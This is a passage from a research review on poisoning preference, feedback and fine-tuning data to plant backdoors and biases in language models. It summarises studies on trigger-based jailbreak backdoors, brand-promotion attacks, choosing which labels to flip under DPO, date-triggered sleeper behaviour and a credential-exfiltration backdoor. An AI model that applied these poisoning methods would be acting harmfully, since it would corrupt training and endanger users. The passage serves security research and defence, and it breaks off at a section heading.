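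*Best-of-Venom* tests attacks with the same aim as the soft-drink company whose staff upvote every mention of its product. Baumgärtner and colleagues chose six targets: Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Shell, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Antifa. For each target, they tried to make a model mention it favourably without being asked and, in separate attacks, to mention it with hostility. None of the attacks used a trigger. They ran each one on two datasets, the Reddit comparisons in Stanford Human Preferences and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, for a total of 24 attacks.

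The attackers wrote their own answers, using Google's PaLM 2 to rewrite a preferred answer so that it mentioned the target with the desired sentiment. They then added three kinds of comparison to the dataset. In an attack that praised Coca-Cola, these would be:

- an answer praising Coca-Cola beats an answer that people had rejected;
- an answer praising Coca-Cola beats one criticising it;
- an answer that people had rejected, with no planted mention, beats one criticising Coca-Cola.

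The attackers poisoned 3,500 comparisons in the Reddit data (1 percent) and 2,000 in Anthropic's (4.6 percent). They also added their preferred answers to the SFT data. Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained the policy, an 11B version of Google's Flan-T5, with three rounds of rejection sampling instead of PPO. In each round, the policy wrote 32 answers to each prompt.

An attack counted as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted became more common over the three rounds and reached at least 10 percent of the top-ranked answers. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. In ten of the twelve attempts at praise, the model mentioned the target in at least 95 percent of its answers. Hostile mentions were harder to produce, and five attacks ended with the wanted mentions in 3 percent of answers or fewer.

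The reward model's scores help explain the difference. The next table shows how often it scored a planted answer higher than the one people had originally chosen.

| Dataset and aim | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, praise | 30.5% | 95.2% |
| Anthropic, criticism | 13.9% | 80.4% |
| Reddit, praise | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| Reddit, criticism | 67.4% | 88.5% |

When this figure was below 82.8 percent, every attack failed except one against Coca-Cola, in which hostile mentions still reached 11.2 percent. A simple majority is not enough, probably because a planted answer has to beat 31 others to enter the next round of training. The clean reward model for the Reddit data already preferred most of the planted answers, which would have helped the attackers. It may have preferred them because PaLM 2 wrote better than many Reddit users.

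The policy also had to produce the mentions in the first place. All the attacks succeeded when more than 5.3 percent of the policy's answers after SFT, or about 1.7 of the 32 samples, contained the wanted mention. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need a target that the clean model already mentions about that often. Few brands are likely to meet that condition, so the attack is a better guide to poisoned public datasets than to dishonest votes in a chat window.

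The model often mentioned the target, such as Coca-Cola, even when the question had nothing to do with it, and users would notice. But the reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the attack.

### Promoting a single answer

The narrowest goal is to raise or lower the score of one chosen answer. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) took the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest and tried to make it score at least as high as the others. They flipped the labels on comparisons in which the losing answer resembled this target.

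Flipping 0.3 percent of the labels, or about 90, in a 30,000-entry version of PKU-SafeRLHF gave a 100 percent success rate against a reward model built on LLaMA-7B. Demoting the best answer worked just as well. Wu and colleagues then ran RLHF with a randomly chosen target, which the unpoisoned policy selected less than 1 percent of the time. Flipping 1 percent of the labels raised that rate to 93 percent, and flipping 5 percent raised it to 99 percent.

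Wu and colleagues offer an explanation for why these figures seem to contradict the majority calculation. The dataset covers a limited set of prompts and contains many identical answers, so each target has a cluster of comparisons about similar answers. If such a cluster held 120 comparisons, flipping 90 of them would give the attacker a 75 percent majority within it, even though those flips make up only 0.3 percent of the whole dataset.

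The attack was less effective elsewhere. On Amazon product reviews, 1 percent poisoning gave a success rate of 60 to 70 percent, and complete success required 5 percent. In two of three simulated robot tasks, even 10 percent poisoning gave a success rate of just over 50 percent. Wu and colleagues ran each of those experiments five times but the language-model experiment only once, so the language-model result, which is the most alarming, is the least certain. That result probably depends on how repetitive the dataset is.

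### PoisonBench

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. All its attacks use a trigger, usually the question "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to shift a model's behaviour without one, although people often cite them alongside *Best-of-Venom* because the goals are similar.

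The first attack, content injection, poisoned 3 percent of an Anthropic dataset with answers that mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. After DPO, the poisoned models mentioned these targets more often than clean models did when the prompt contained the trigger. The average increase across the four targets ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Without the trigger, the frequency usually changed by less than 2 points.

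The second attack, alignment deterioration, poisoned 5 percent of UltraFeedback, in which each answer has separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. It swapped labels so that the answer worse on one of these qualities was marked as preferred. With the trigger present, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on a separate reward model's scale, and honesty fell by 0.2 to 12 points.

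Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, content injection raised mentions by 8 points in the smallest model, 78 in the 14B model and 54 in the 32B model, but in Llama 2 the effect fell from 67 points at 7B to 12 at 13B.

The choice of trigger mattered a lot, unlike in Rando and Tramèr's tests on reward models. Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla 5.6 points more often than a clean model did when the trigger was "What do you think?", 6.7 points more often with "please", and 96.6 points more often with "SUDO". This broadly fits the idea that honest votes counteract the attacker's, because many honest prompts contain "please" and almost none contain "SUDO". It doesn't explain every result, since a smiley worked no better than "please" and the ordinary word "think" worked fairly well.

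Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01 to 5 percent. They describe the relationship as log-linear and conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can have a substantial effect. Their own formulas suggest otherwise. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B, the formula is

log f = 143.37 · r − 7.41

where f is the frequency of mentions and r the poisoning rate, both as fractions. The frequency thus grows exponentially with the rate. It is 0.06 percent with no poison, 0.07 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent, 4.5 percent at 3 percent and 79 percent at 5 percent. Small amounts do very little, and most of the damage comes at the end. The formulas are only rough guides, since the one for Trump in the same model predicts a frequency above 100 percent at 3 percent poisoning.

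In a further experiment, Fu and colleagues used dates as the trigger, labelling each clean prompt with the year 2022 or 2023 and each poisoned prompt with 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It also fell to 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, although those labels did not appear in this training, and it remained 63 for 2020 and 2021. The model had learned a rule about dates, so a backdoor of this kind could stay inactive until a certain year and then remain active. Version numbers worked in the same way, though less strongly in this model.

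### From a narrow habit to a general one

The date experiment raises the question of how far poisoned behaviour can spread beyond its original subject. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Most researchers studying this effect have trained models on example answers. If a few hundred votes for one bad habit could have the same effect, feedback poisoning could cause harm beyond the behaviour that the votes rewarded.

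*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) finds that fine-tuning a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single domain reversed its preferences in seven other domains. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model from which the reward model was built.

The study traces the reversal to two changes in how the reward model represents answers. Fine-tuning on any narrow subject, harmful or not, brought the representations of sound and harmful answers closer together. Fine-tuning on harmful data also moved the representations of harmful answers to the side that receives positive scores. A reward model trained on harmless but narrow feedback would therefore undergo only the first change.

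The experiment trained the reward model on a concentrated set of harmful pairs after its normal training. In a dataset of user feedback, the attacker's votes would normally be mixed with honest votes from many domains. The honest votes would work against any spread of the attack to those domains, just as they would work against an untriggered attack on general harmfulness. A developer who fine-tunes an existing reward model on a small batch of new feedback about one subject would be more vulnerable to such spread.

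The evidence from policies trained on mixed data is weaker. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only conversations about murder, at a 3 percent poisoning rate, their trigger had little effect on other harmful topics. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, harmful behaviour often spread between settings, but users' votes rewarded it repeatedly over several rounds of training.

As a side effect, RankPoison also raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4 to 9.9 percent when Wang and colleagues chose the flips carefully, and to 16.7 percent when they left out the step that protects safety training. The labels they flipped to influence length were also safety labels, so some flips directly rewarded the more harmful answer. This can explain the increase without the model having learned a general tendency to give harmful answers.

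## How the training method changes the outcome

The same poisoned comparisons can produce a working backdoor under one training method and have almost no effect under another. DPO seems easier to poison because it trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### PPO and DPO with the same poisoned data

DPO and PPO were about equally hard to poison when the comparisons to poison were chosen at random. The triggered attack by Pathmanathan and colleagues needed a poisoning rate of about 4 to 5 percent under DPO, and Rando and Tramèr's needed about 5 percent under PPO. Both teams attacked LLaMA-2 7B with the same data.

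This comparison is loose because Pathmanathan and colleagues took the PPO figure from the earlier paper rather than running PPO themselves. They also trained for up to five passes over the data, whereas Rando and Tramèr mostly ran PPO for one, and extra passes strengthened the backdoor under both methods. With a random 4 percent of the data poisoned, the trigger lowered a clean reward model's score for LLaMA-2's answers by 0.41 points after two passes of DPO and by 3.02 points after five.

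Lowering β, which lets the policy move further from the starting model, also made the backdoor stronger. Any poisoning threshold for DPO or PPO therefore depends on ordinary training settings that an attacker usually doesn't know.

### Choosing which comparisons to poison

DPO becomes much easier to poison when the attacker can pick the most influential comparisons. Pathmanathan and colleagues did this in three steps:

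1. Train a policy with DPO on the clean data.
2. Use that policy to calculate a score for every comparison, s = β · g(chosen) − β · g(rejected).
3. Take the comparisons with the highest scores, add the trigger to their prompts and swap their labels.

As before, g measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The score s, called the DPO score, is DPO's equivalent of the gap between two reward scores. When s is high, the clean policy strongly favors the answer the human chose, so the swapped label strongly contradicts the policy.

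As in reward-model training, a comparison's effect is scaled by the probability given to the opposite vote. For a swapped comparison, the clean policy would put this probability at σ(s), where s is the log-odds it gives the original vote. The scaling factor is 0.95 if s is 3, but only 0.5 if s is 0, when the policy rates the two answers equally.

The advantage of selecting comparisons over choosing them at random should take time to develop, because g starts at zero for every answer, which gives every comparison a factor of 0.5. The LLaMA-2 results fit this. At 0.5 percent poisoning, GPT-4's harmfulness rating for triggered answers rose from 2.09 after two passes to 3.42 after five when the attacker selected the comparisons, but only from 1.99 to 2.26 when they were chosen at random.

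The next table gives the results after five passes. GPT-4 rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the reward gap is how far the trigger lowered a clean reward model's score.

| Poisoning rate | GPT-4 rating, random | GPT-4 rating, selected | Reward gap, random | Reward gap, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
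| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

About 212 selected comparisons did roughly as much damage as 1,700 random ones, which is the basis for the main claim that 0.5 percent is enough to poison DPO. The claim holds less well for Mistral 7B, where the reward gap after five passes was 1.62 at 0.5 percent and 4.57 at 1 percent.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried more elaborate ways of choosing comparisons. Ranking them by how closely their effect on the weights matched the average effect beat random choice but not the DPO score. Spreading the selected comparisons over different subjects did not improve the results.

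They suspect that PPO's two stages protect it from this kind of selection. Their evidence is that Rando and Tramèr's simulated insider, who picked comparisons by the gap in a clean reward model's scores, gained little from doing so. This evidence is rather weak, because Rando and Tramèr tested the insider mainly on reward models, where 212 random flips had already caused most of the possible damage. Better selection could add little there, but it might matter more for the policy.

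A chat user could not carry out the selected attack. It requires the whole dataset, a policy trained on the clean version of it, the exact probability the policy gives every stored answer, and the ability to change other people's records. An attacker without access to the target model might calculate the scores on a different one, but the best comparisons to poison vary between models. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared about 47 of the 212 comparisons in their top 0.5 percent, or 22 percent, where chance alone would give about one. LLaMA-2 shared almost none with either. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured this overlap but did not report an attack that used one model's choices against another.

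### Preferring an answer without giving it

A model can learn to rank the attacker's answer above the alternative and still rarely give it. Wu, Hong and colleagues found an example of this in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026). Most of their attacks hide backdoors in SFT data that also raises benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use it, but they also ran one test with DPO.

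The trigger in that test was the subject of artificial intelligence rather than a particular word. The attacker wanted the model to express a negative view of AI, without being asked for one, whenever a prompt concerned the subject. In each poisoned comparison, the chosen answer did this and the rejected answer gave similar information without the opinion. Wu and colleagues took two public models that had already been through SFT and trained each for one pass of DPO on a set in which 10 percent of the comparisons were poisoned.

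| | Pythia-2.8B, before | Pythia-2.8B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training comparisons ranked as the attacker wanted | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| Negative answers to new prompts about AI | 1% | 30% | 1% | 7% |

The model that learned the ranking slightly better was much less likely to generate the answers it ranked higher. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because DPO trains a relative preference. The loss depends only on the difference in β · g between the chosen and rejected answers, so training can succeed without making the chosen answer more likely.

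Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes both answers less likely, so that g is −5 for the chosen answer and −45 for the rejected one. The loss is then −log σ(4), or about 0.02, which is close to its minimum of zero. Yet the chosen answer is about 150 times less likely than before training, and the lost probability has gone to answers that appear in neither column of the dataset. SFT can't lower its loss this way, because its loss for an example answer y is −log π(y), which falls only if that answer becomes more likely.

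Under PPO, Rando and Tramèr needed about ten times as many poisoned comparisons to corrupt the policy as to corrupt the reward model. DPO uses one network for both ranking and answering, but a similar gap remains between the two.

However, Wu and colleagues measured the rankings on comparisons from the training set and the behaviour on new prompts, so some of the shortfall may be an ordinary failure to generalise. Rankings of new comparisons about AI would help separate the two explanations. Each result also comes from a single run. The SFT attacks in the same study reached success rates of 82 to 100 percent at poisoning rates of 2 to 10 percent, but they were tested on other tasks, such as labelling the sentiment of a tweet, where the model has far fewer ways to answer.

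DPO does not always block a change in behaviour. In PoisonBench, whose training recipe Wu and colleagues adapted, DPO on poisoned data made some models mention a target far more often. The attacker's goal probably matters too. A model trained away from one neutral answer about AI can still give many other neutral answers, but when training makes refusals less likely, the main alternative is to comply. This may be why jailbreak backdoors work well under DPO even though the loss guarantees only a ranking.

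### Poisoning more than one stage

Developers usually run SFT and preference training one after the other, so an attack on one stage has to survive the next, although poison in that next stage may strengthen it. Sanderson and colleagues tested these combinations in June 2026 on Llama-3 8B and on three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The researchers poisoned refusals in the SFT data with a trigger sentence. They also added the sentence to random comparisons from the Anthropic harmlessness data and swapped the labels on those comparisons. A person then judged whether the final model complied with triggered requests that it had not seen in training.

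Clean preference training, whether DPO or PPO, suppressed the SFT backdoor in every model. The next table gives results for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, when DPO followed SFT.

| Refusals poisoned in SFT | Comparisons poisoned in DPO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues add the 0.5 and 1 percent in the fourth row to get 1.5 percent, and compare that with 1.5 percent in DPO alone. But the 0.5 percent is of 4,500 refusals, or about 22 examples, while the 1 percent is of the Anthropic comparisons, or about 425 examples if the team used all of them. Splitting the poison therefore took roughly 450 examples, while DPO alone took about 640 at 1.5 percent and 850 at 2 percent. By this count, the combined attack needs even less poison than they suggest. But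 adding the 22 SFT examples requires the ability to write harmful answers into the training set, which is more access than a vote gives.

With DPO alone, poisoning 2 percent of the data was enough in the study by Sanderson's team, less than half the share Pathmanathan and colleagues needed when they poisoned comparisons at random. The two studies used different models, and Sanderson's team trained all the weights, whereas Pathmanathan's trained a small set of added ones. Sanderson's team also used a generous measure of success, which counted replies that agreed to help but gave no harmful detail.

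#### Poisoned SFT before PPO

When PPO followed SFT, poisoning only the SFT data or only the reward model's data did not work. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning the reward model's data alone failed even at a rate of 5 percent. When they also poisoned 2 percent of the refusals in the SFT data, the backdoor survived in the larger models. The combined attack failed on Qwen3 1.7B even when they raised the reward model's poisoning rate to 10 percent.

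This is probably because the policy hardly ever complies with a harmful request after clean SFT on thousands of refusals, so a corrupted reward model has almost no compliant answers to reward. After poisoned SFT, the policy gives compliant answers from the start. Training with a clean reward model then removes this behavior, while training with a corrupted one preserves it.

Sanderson and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that preference training only deactivates an SFT backdoor rather than removing it. Their three-stage experiment counts against this. They poisoned the SFT data, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model, using Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B. If the backdoor had only been dormant after DPO, the poisoned PPO stage should have revived it, but it mostly did not. A backdoor planted during DPO did last through poisoned PPO. A clean stage between two poisoned ones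 therefore seems to protect the model, at least against this attack.

The combined attacks also depend on the same trigger appearing in both stages. Sanderson and colleagues tested two independent attackers with different triggers on Llama-3 8B. With PPO, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the other trigger had almost none. With DPO, the trigger from the DPO stage had a large effect and the SFT trigger had a small one. Attackers who poison the same model independently are therefore unlikely to help each other much.

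#### Does the PPO attack need poisoned SFT data?

Poisoning the reward model alone failed, which seems to contradict Rando and Tramèr's remark that their attack also works with clean SFT data. Both could be right, because the starting models differed. Rando and Tramèr used the preferred answers from Anthropic's conversations as SFT data, and these include many weak or evasive replies. Sanderson's team trained on 4,500 explicit refusals, so their policy probably produced far fewer harmful answers for PPO to reward. Still, the failure is better evidence because it was measured, while Rando and Tramèr gave no figures for their remark. All of their reported runs used poisoned SFT data, so the 5 percent threshold for PPO is best read as the result of poisoning both stages. That makes PPO look safer against an attacker who can only vote, since votes don't normally enter SFT as example answers.

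### What the theory says about numbers

These experiments involve a handful of small models, so their results may not hold in general. The available theorems cover log-linear policies, which are much simpler than language models. A log-linear policy scores each answer with a weighted sum of fixed features and converts the scores into probabilities. Training changes only the weights. In these theorems, the attacker knows everything about the data and the training, and wants training to produce a particular target policy.

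Yang and colleagues prove a simple lower bound for an attacker who flips labels. The gradient of the loss is the direction and strength of the push that training gives to the weights. Let G be the length of the gradient of the clean DPO loss at the target policy. For training to end exactly at the target, the attacker must flip at least

G / (2β)

labels. The proof takes only a few lines. Training settles where the total push is zero, so the flips must cancel a push of length G. Each flip changes the push by β times the difference between the two answers' features, and this difference has a length of at most 2 because no answer's features have a length above 1. A single flip can therefore cancel at most 2β. If G is 40 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 200 flips.

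G depends on β because every honest comparison contributes a push proportional to β. Apart from a separate penalty on the weights, β therefore appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancels out. Without this cancellation, the formula would suggest that a low β protects the model, which is the opposite of what Pathmanathan and colleagues observed.

The bound agrees with the majority calculation for attacks without a trigger. G sums the pushes from all honest comparisons, so doubling the honest data roughly doubles the number of flips needed to reach the same target, unless a trigger gives the attacker features that no honest comparison contains.

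An attack needs at least as many flips as the bound, but it may fail however many comparisons are flipped. The attacker can flip only comparisons already in the dataset, and their combined effect may not produce the change the attacker wants. Deciding whether any set of flips works is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who adds invented comparisons without changing existing ones. When there is no honest data, the number of comparisons needed to attack DPO grows with the square of the distance between the starting model's weights and the target's, minus an allowance for how close to the target the attacker has to get. When there is honest data, they construct attacks whose size grows in proportion to the dataset.

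The construction behind this last result proves only that a number of comparisons proportional to the size of the dataset is enough for the attacker. Yang and colleagues overstate the result slightly when they say the attacker needs that many. The lower bound that Nika and colleagues give for DPO gets weaker as the honest data grows, and eventually rules out nothing.

Their comparison of DPO with RLHF has the same limitation, since it applies only when the target is very far from the starting model or the honest dataset is small. It implies that DPO becomes relatively harder to poison as that distance grows, because DPO tends to keep the weights near their starting values. Because the result is this limited, it doesn't conflict with Pathmanathan and colleagues' finding that well-chosen flips can make DPO easy to poison, and it gives a developer little reason to choose one method over the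 other.

### Rewards from automatic checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same problem several times, the program scores each answer, and training favours the answers that scored above the group's average.

Sanderson and colleagues point out that this leaves an attacker no preference labels to poison. A developer who also trains on votes is still exposed to that attack.

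Attackers can also poison the training problems. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, a team mostly from Harbin Institute of Technology added 200 poisoned problems to training sets of about 8,000 to 13,000 and left the checker untouched. The attack is possible because the checker marks only the final answer, so the reward does not penalise harmful text elsewhere in a response.

When the trigger text accompanied requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 31 percent of them before the attack and 64.5 percent after it. On two similar tests, the rate rose from 18 to 59 percent and from 21 to 72 percent. The model scored about the same in mathematics, science and coding as it did after clean training, and it was about as safe when the trigger was absent. A small reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, was no safer. The attack succeeded 83 percent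 of the time when the working was short and 87 percent when it was long.

The team also compared three training methods, using 50 to 200 poisoned examples for each. SFT was the easiest to poison, with 50 examples having about the same effect as 200 in RLVR. But the RLVR backdoor generalized much more to harmful requests unlike those in training, such as writing malicious programs or carrying out tasks as an agent. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack on Qwen2.5-3B succeeded on 81.9 percent of these requests after RLVR and 38.9 percent after SFT. This somewhat supports Rando and Tramèr's argument that reinforcement learning makes a backdoor more general.

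RLHF was the hardest to poison, but the test was rather one-sided. It used 200 examples, less than a tenth of the roughly 2,100 comparisons that Rando and Tramèr needed, so a weak effect would be expected.

The attacker in this scenario contributes to a dataset of training problems, which a chat user normally can't do. The trigger is also a long set of instructions rather than a single word, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes it easier to detect.

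### Feedback that edits written instructions

Some agents learn from feedback without changing their weights. SkillOpt, for example, keeps a text file of advice, called a skill, which the agent reads before every task. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, and the system compares its results with reference answers. A language model then studies the failures and proposes edits to the file. The system keeps the edits only if they raise the agent's score on a separate set of validation tasks.

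In November 2026, Koh, Lee and colleagues attacked SkillOpt in *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*. The poisoned feedback consisted of tasks with false reference answers, not votes. When a question contained a certain tag, the reference answer was a fixed phrase the attacker had chosen. The agent gave a different answer, the system marked it as a failure, and the analyst tried to work out a rule that would prevent such failures.

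On a question-answering task, the attack succeeded in all three runs. The training set had 400 questions, 30 percent of them poisoned, and the validation set was clean. Each finished skill contained the attacker's rule, and the agent gave the planted phrase for all 200 new questions with the tag and for none of the 200 without it. In the run with a matching comparison, the agent answered 169 of 200 ordinary questions correctly with the poisoned skill and 171 with a skill trained on honest feedback.

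On a spreadsheet task, the same approach failed in all three runs. The attacker wanted the agent to write a phrase into a particular cell whenever the tag appeared, but the analyst turned the examples into general advice and dropped the exact wording. When Koh and colleagues then told the analyst to preserve exact text, it proposed the rule in every run, but in two of them the system removed the rule when it cut the list of edits to the permitted length. In the third run, the rule reached the final skill and worked on 32 of 40 new tasks. Because the researchers had altered the system, these later results help explain the failure but don't count as successful attacks.

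When training changes a model's weights, a bad behaviour usually becomes more frequent as the amount of poison increases. A written rule can take effect all at once, and whether the system keeps it depends on how it writes, ranks and tests its edits. In a smaller question-answering experiment with 10 poisoned questions out of 100, the analyst wrote the rule, but the system rejected it after testing it on a clean validation set. When Koh and colleagues also poisoned 5 of the 100 validation answers, the system adopted the rule. The system can also adopt a rule that doesn't improve the score if it is in the same batch as a useful edit.

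Koh and colleagues did not test votes, so it is uncertain whether a user could plant a rule by rating an agent's work. A bare thumbs-down gives the analyst much less information than a reference answer that contains the attacker's exact phrase. A written rule is easier to find and remove than a change spread over billions of weights. In the one question-answering run where the researchers deleted the rule from the file, the agent stopped giving the planted phrase without retraining.

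## How many poisoned ratings an attack needs

Researchers have so far mostly reported how many poisoned ratings an attack needs as a percentage of a fairly small training set. The Anthropic harmlessness data that several teams poisoned contain 42,537 comparisons, so 0.5 percent is about 212 and 5 percent is about 2,127. A popular chatbot might collect ten million comparisons, of which the same percentages would be 50,000 and 500,000.

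A popular chatbot is harder to poison if success depends on the share of the data that an attacker controls, because the attacker has to submit more ratings as honest users submit more. If success depends on the absolute number of poisoned ratings, a few hundred might be enough however many honest ratings there are, and one person could submit them in a few evenings.

### Evidence that the number matters

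The best-known evidence that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Larger models usually train on more text, so an attacker who needed a fixed share would need more poisoned examples for each new generation. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models do require more.

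The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger and hundreds of random tokens. The goal was to make the models write gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035 percent for the smallest.

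Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to training on feedback. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless requests with ordinary answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with a trigger and compliant answers. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96 percent of harmful requests with the trigger and refused all harmful requests without it.

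They also attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In one experiment, the model learned to answer in German when it saw the trigger. Success passed 80 percent at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The team fitted a formula to these results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

In the formula, n is the size of the training set and k is the number of poisoned examples. It predicts that 80 percent success takes about 32 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, 37 in a set of 100,000 and 40 in a set of ten million. These figures are lower than the 50 to 90 the team measured, and ten million is far outside the range they tested. The formula is therefore useful mainly for showing how slowly the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the size of the training set.

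*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because it varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately, across 161 SFT runs. Its backdoor makes an agent upload the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. The runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and a backdoor counted as installed if it worked on at least 90 percent of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, and success became common from about 1,000.

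750 poisoned examples were not enough even when they were 49 percent of the data. This is good evidence that a large share can't compensate for a small number. The evidence that a tiny share is enough is weaker, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

### Diluting dishonest votes

None of those experiments used votes. The closest evidence for user feedback comes from Hillel and colleagues, who trained Zephyr with KTO on 100 poisoned examples of false financial news mixed with 10,000 clean ones. The model then preferred the false headline in 73 percent of two-option questions.

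In Hillel and colleagues' main experiment on financial news, 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned, and the success rate was 80.7 percent. The dilution test used only 100 poisoned examples, about 1 percent of the total, yet its success rate was less than 8 points lower. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback mostly concerns other things and so doesn't cancel that push.

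However, the poison raised Zephyr's rate by only 39 percentage points, from an already high 34 percent. Few of the clean examples can have concerned the four headlines in the attack, so they did little to counter it. The dilution test therefore shows that unrelated feedback doesn't remove a learned preference between two statements. Zephyr rarely repeated planted claims when it answered open questions, so the test isn't evidence that 100 votes can spread a false story to other users.

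### Evidence that the share matters

Rando and Tramèr drew the opposite conclusion from their run with two passes of PPO, which they take as a sign that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen. At a 3 percent poisoning rate, the training set contains about 1,276 poisoned comparisons, so two passes would show the policy about 2,550 triggered prompts, compared with 2,127 in a single pass at 5 percent. The policy trained for two passes still ended up with the weaker backdoor.

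But there are other explanations. The run at 3 percent had far fewer distinct prompts, and repeating a prompt probably teaches a model less than showing it a new one. The two policies also learned from different reward models, and the reward model trained at 3 percent rewarded harmful answers less consistently.

Rando and Tramèr kept the size of the dataset fixed, so raising the poisoning rate from 3 to 5 percent also raised the number of poisoned examples. Their results are therefore consistent with an attack needing either a certain percentage of poisoned examples or a certain number of them.

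The PoisonBench curve has the same problem. Fu and colleagues measured how often a model mentioned Tesla as they raised the poisoning rate r, but they used one dataset throughout. If that dataset has D comparisons and N of them are poisoned, then r is N/D, and their formula for Llama-3-8B becomes

log f = (143.37 / D) · N − 7.41

where f is the frequency of mentions. The version with N fits the measurements exactly as well as the version with r. The two views differ only in what they predict for a larger dataset. If the share matters, doubling D halves the effect of each poisoned example on log f, but if the number matters, the effect of each example stays the same.

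The best evidence on what share of the data an attack must poison comes from Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*. They told one model to write short answers while feeling positive about a target such as Catholicism, then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target. A second model trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference, which they measured by how often it named Catholicism when asked for a favourite.

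Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 training examples had as strong an effect as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, which is the same 40 percent share. The attack had no trigger, and it used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than preference training.

### When honest data counteracts the poison

Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether the clean data could counteract the poison. Draganov and colleagues used no trigger, so their clean examples could counteract it directly. The clean examples that Souly and colleagues added never contained the trigger, so they did little to weaken the backdoor. Hillel and colleagues used no trigger either, but they taught the model claims that other users had almost certainly not voted on, so clean feedback did little to counteract the poison there too.

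Poisoning without a trigger can also damage a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the loss of quality on clean text is roughly proportional to a power of the poisoning rate.

This explanation does not show what would happen to a universal jailbreak backdoor in a large preference dataset. In experiments with harmful requests, Souly and colleagues included exactly one refusal for each poisoned example. They enlarged the training set by adding harmless requests, which do little to teach a model to refuse. A model trained on 100 poisoned examples would therefore also have been trained on 100 refusals, regardless of the training set's size.

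In a set of harmlessness comparisons, by contrast, most new comparisons would involve a harmful prompt and favour the harmless answer, so the training against harmful answers would grow along with the dataset. This may partly explain why Rando and Tramèr needed so many poisoned comparisons to corrupt the policy.

The German experiment with GPT-3.5 avoids this problem, because every clean example was a question answered in English. But the model could already answer in German and had no safety training against doing so. The team also trained on one example at a time, so each poisoned example determined an entire update, whereas developers usually average the updates from many examples.

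### When clean data helps the attacker

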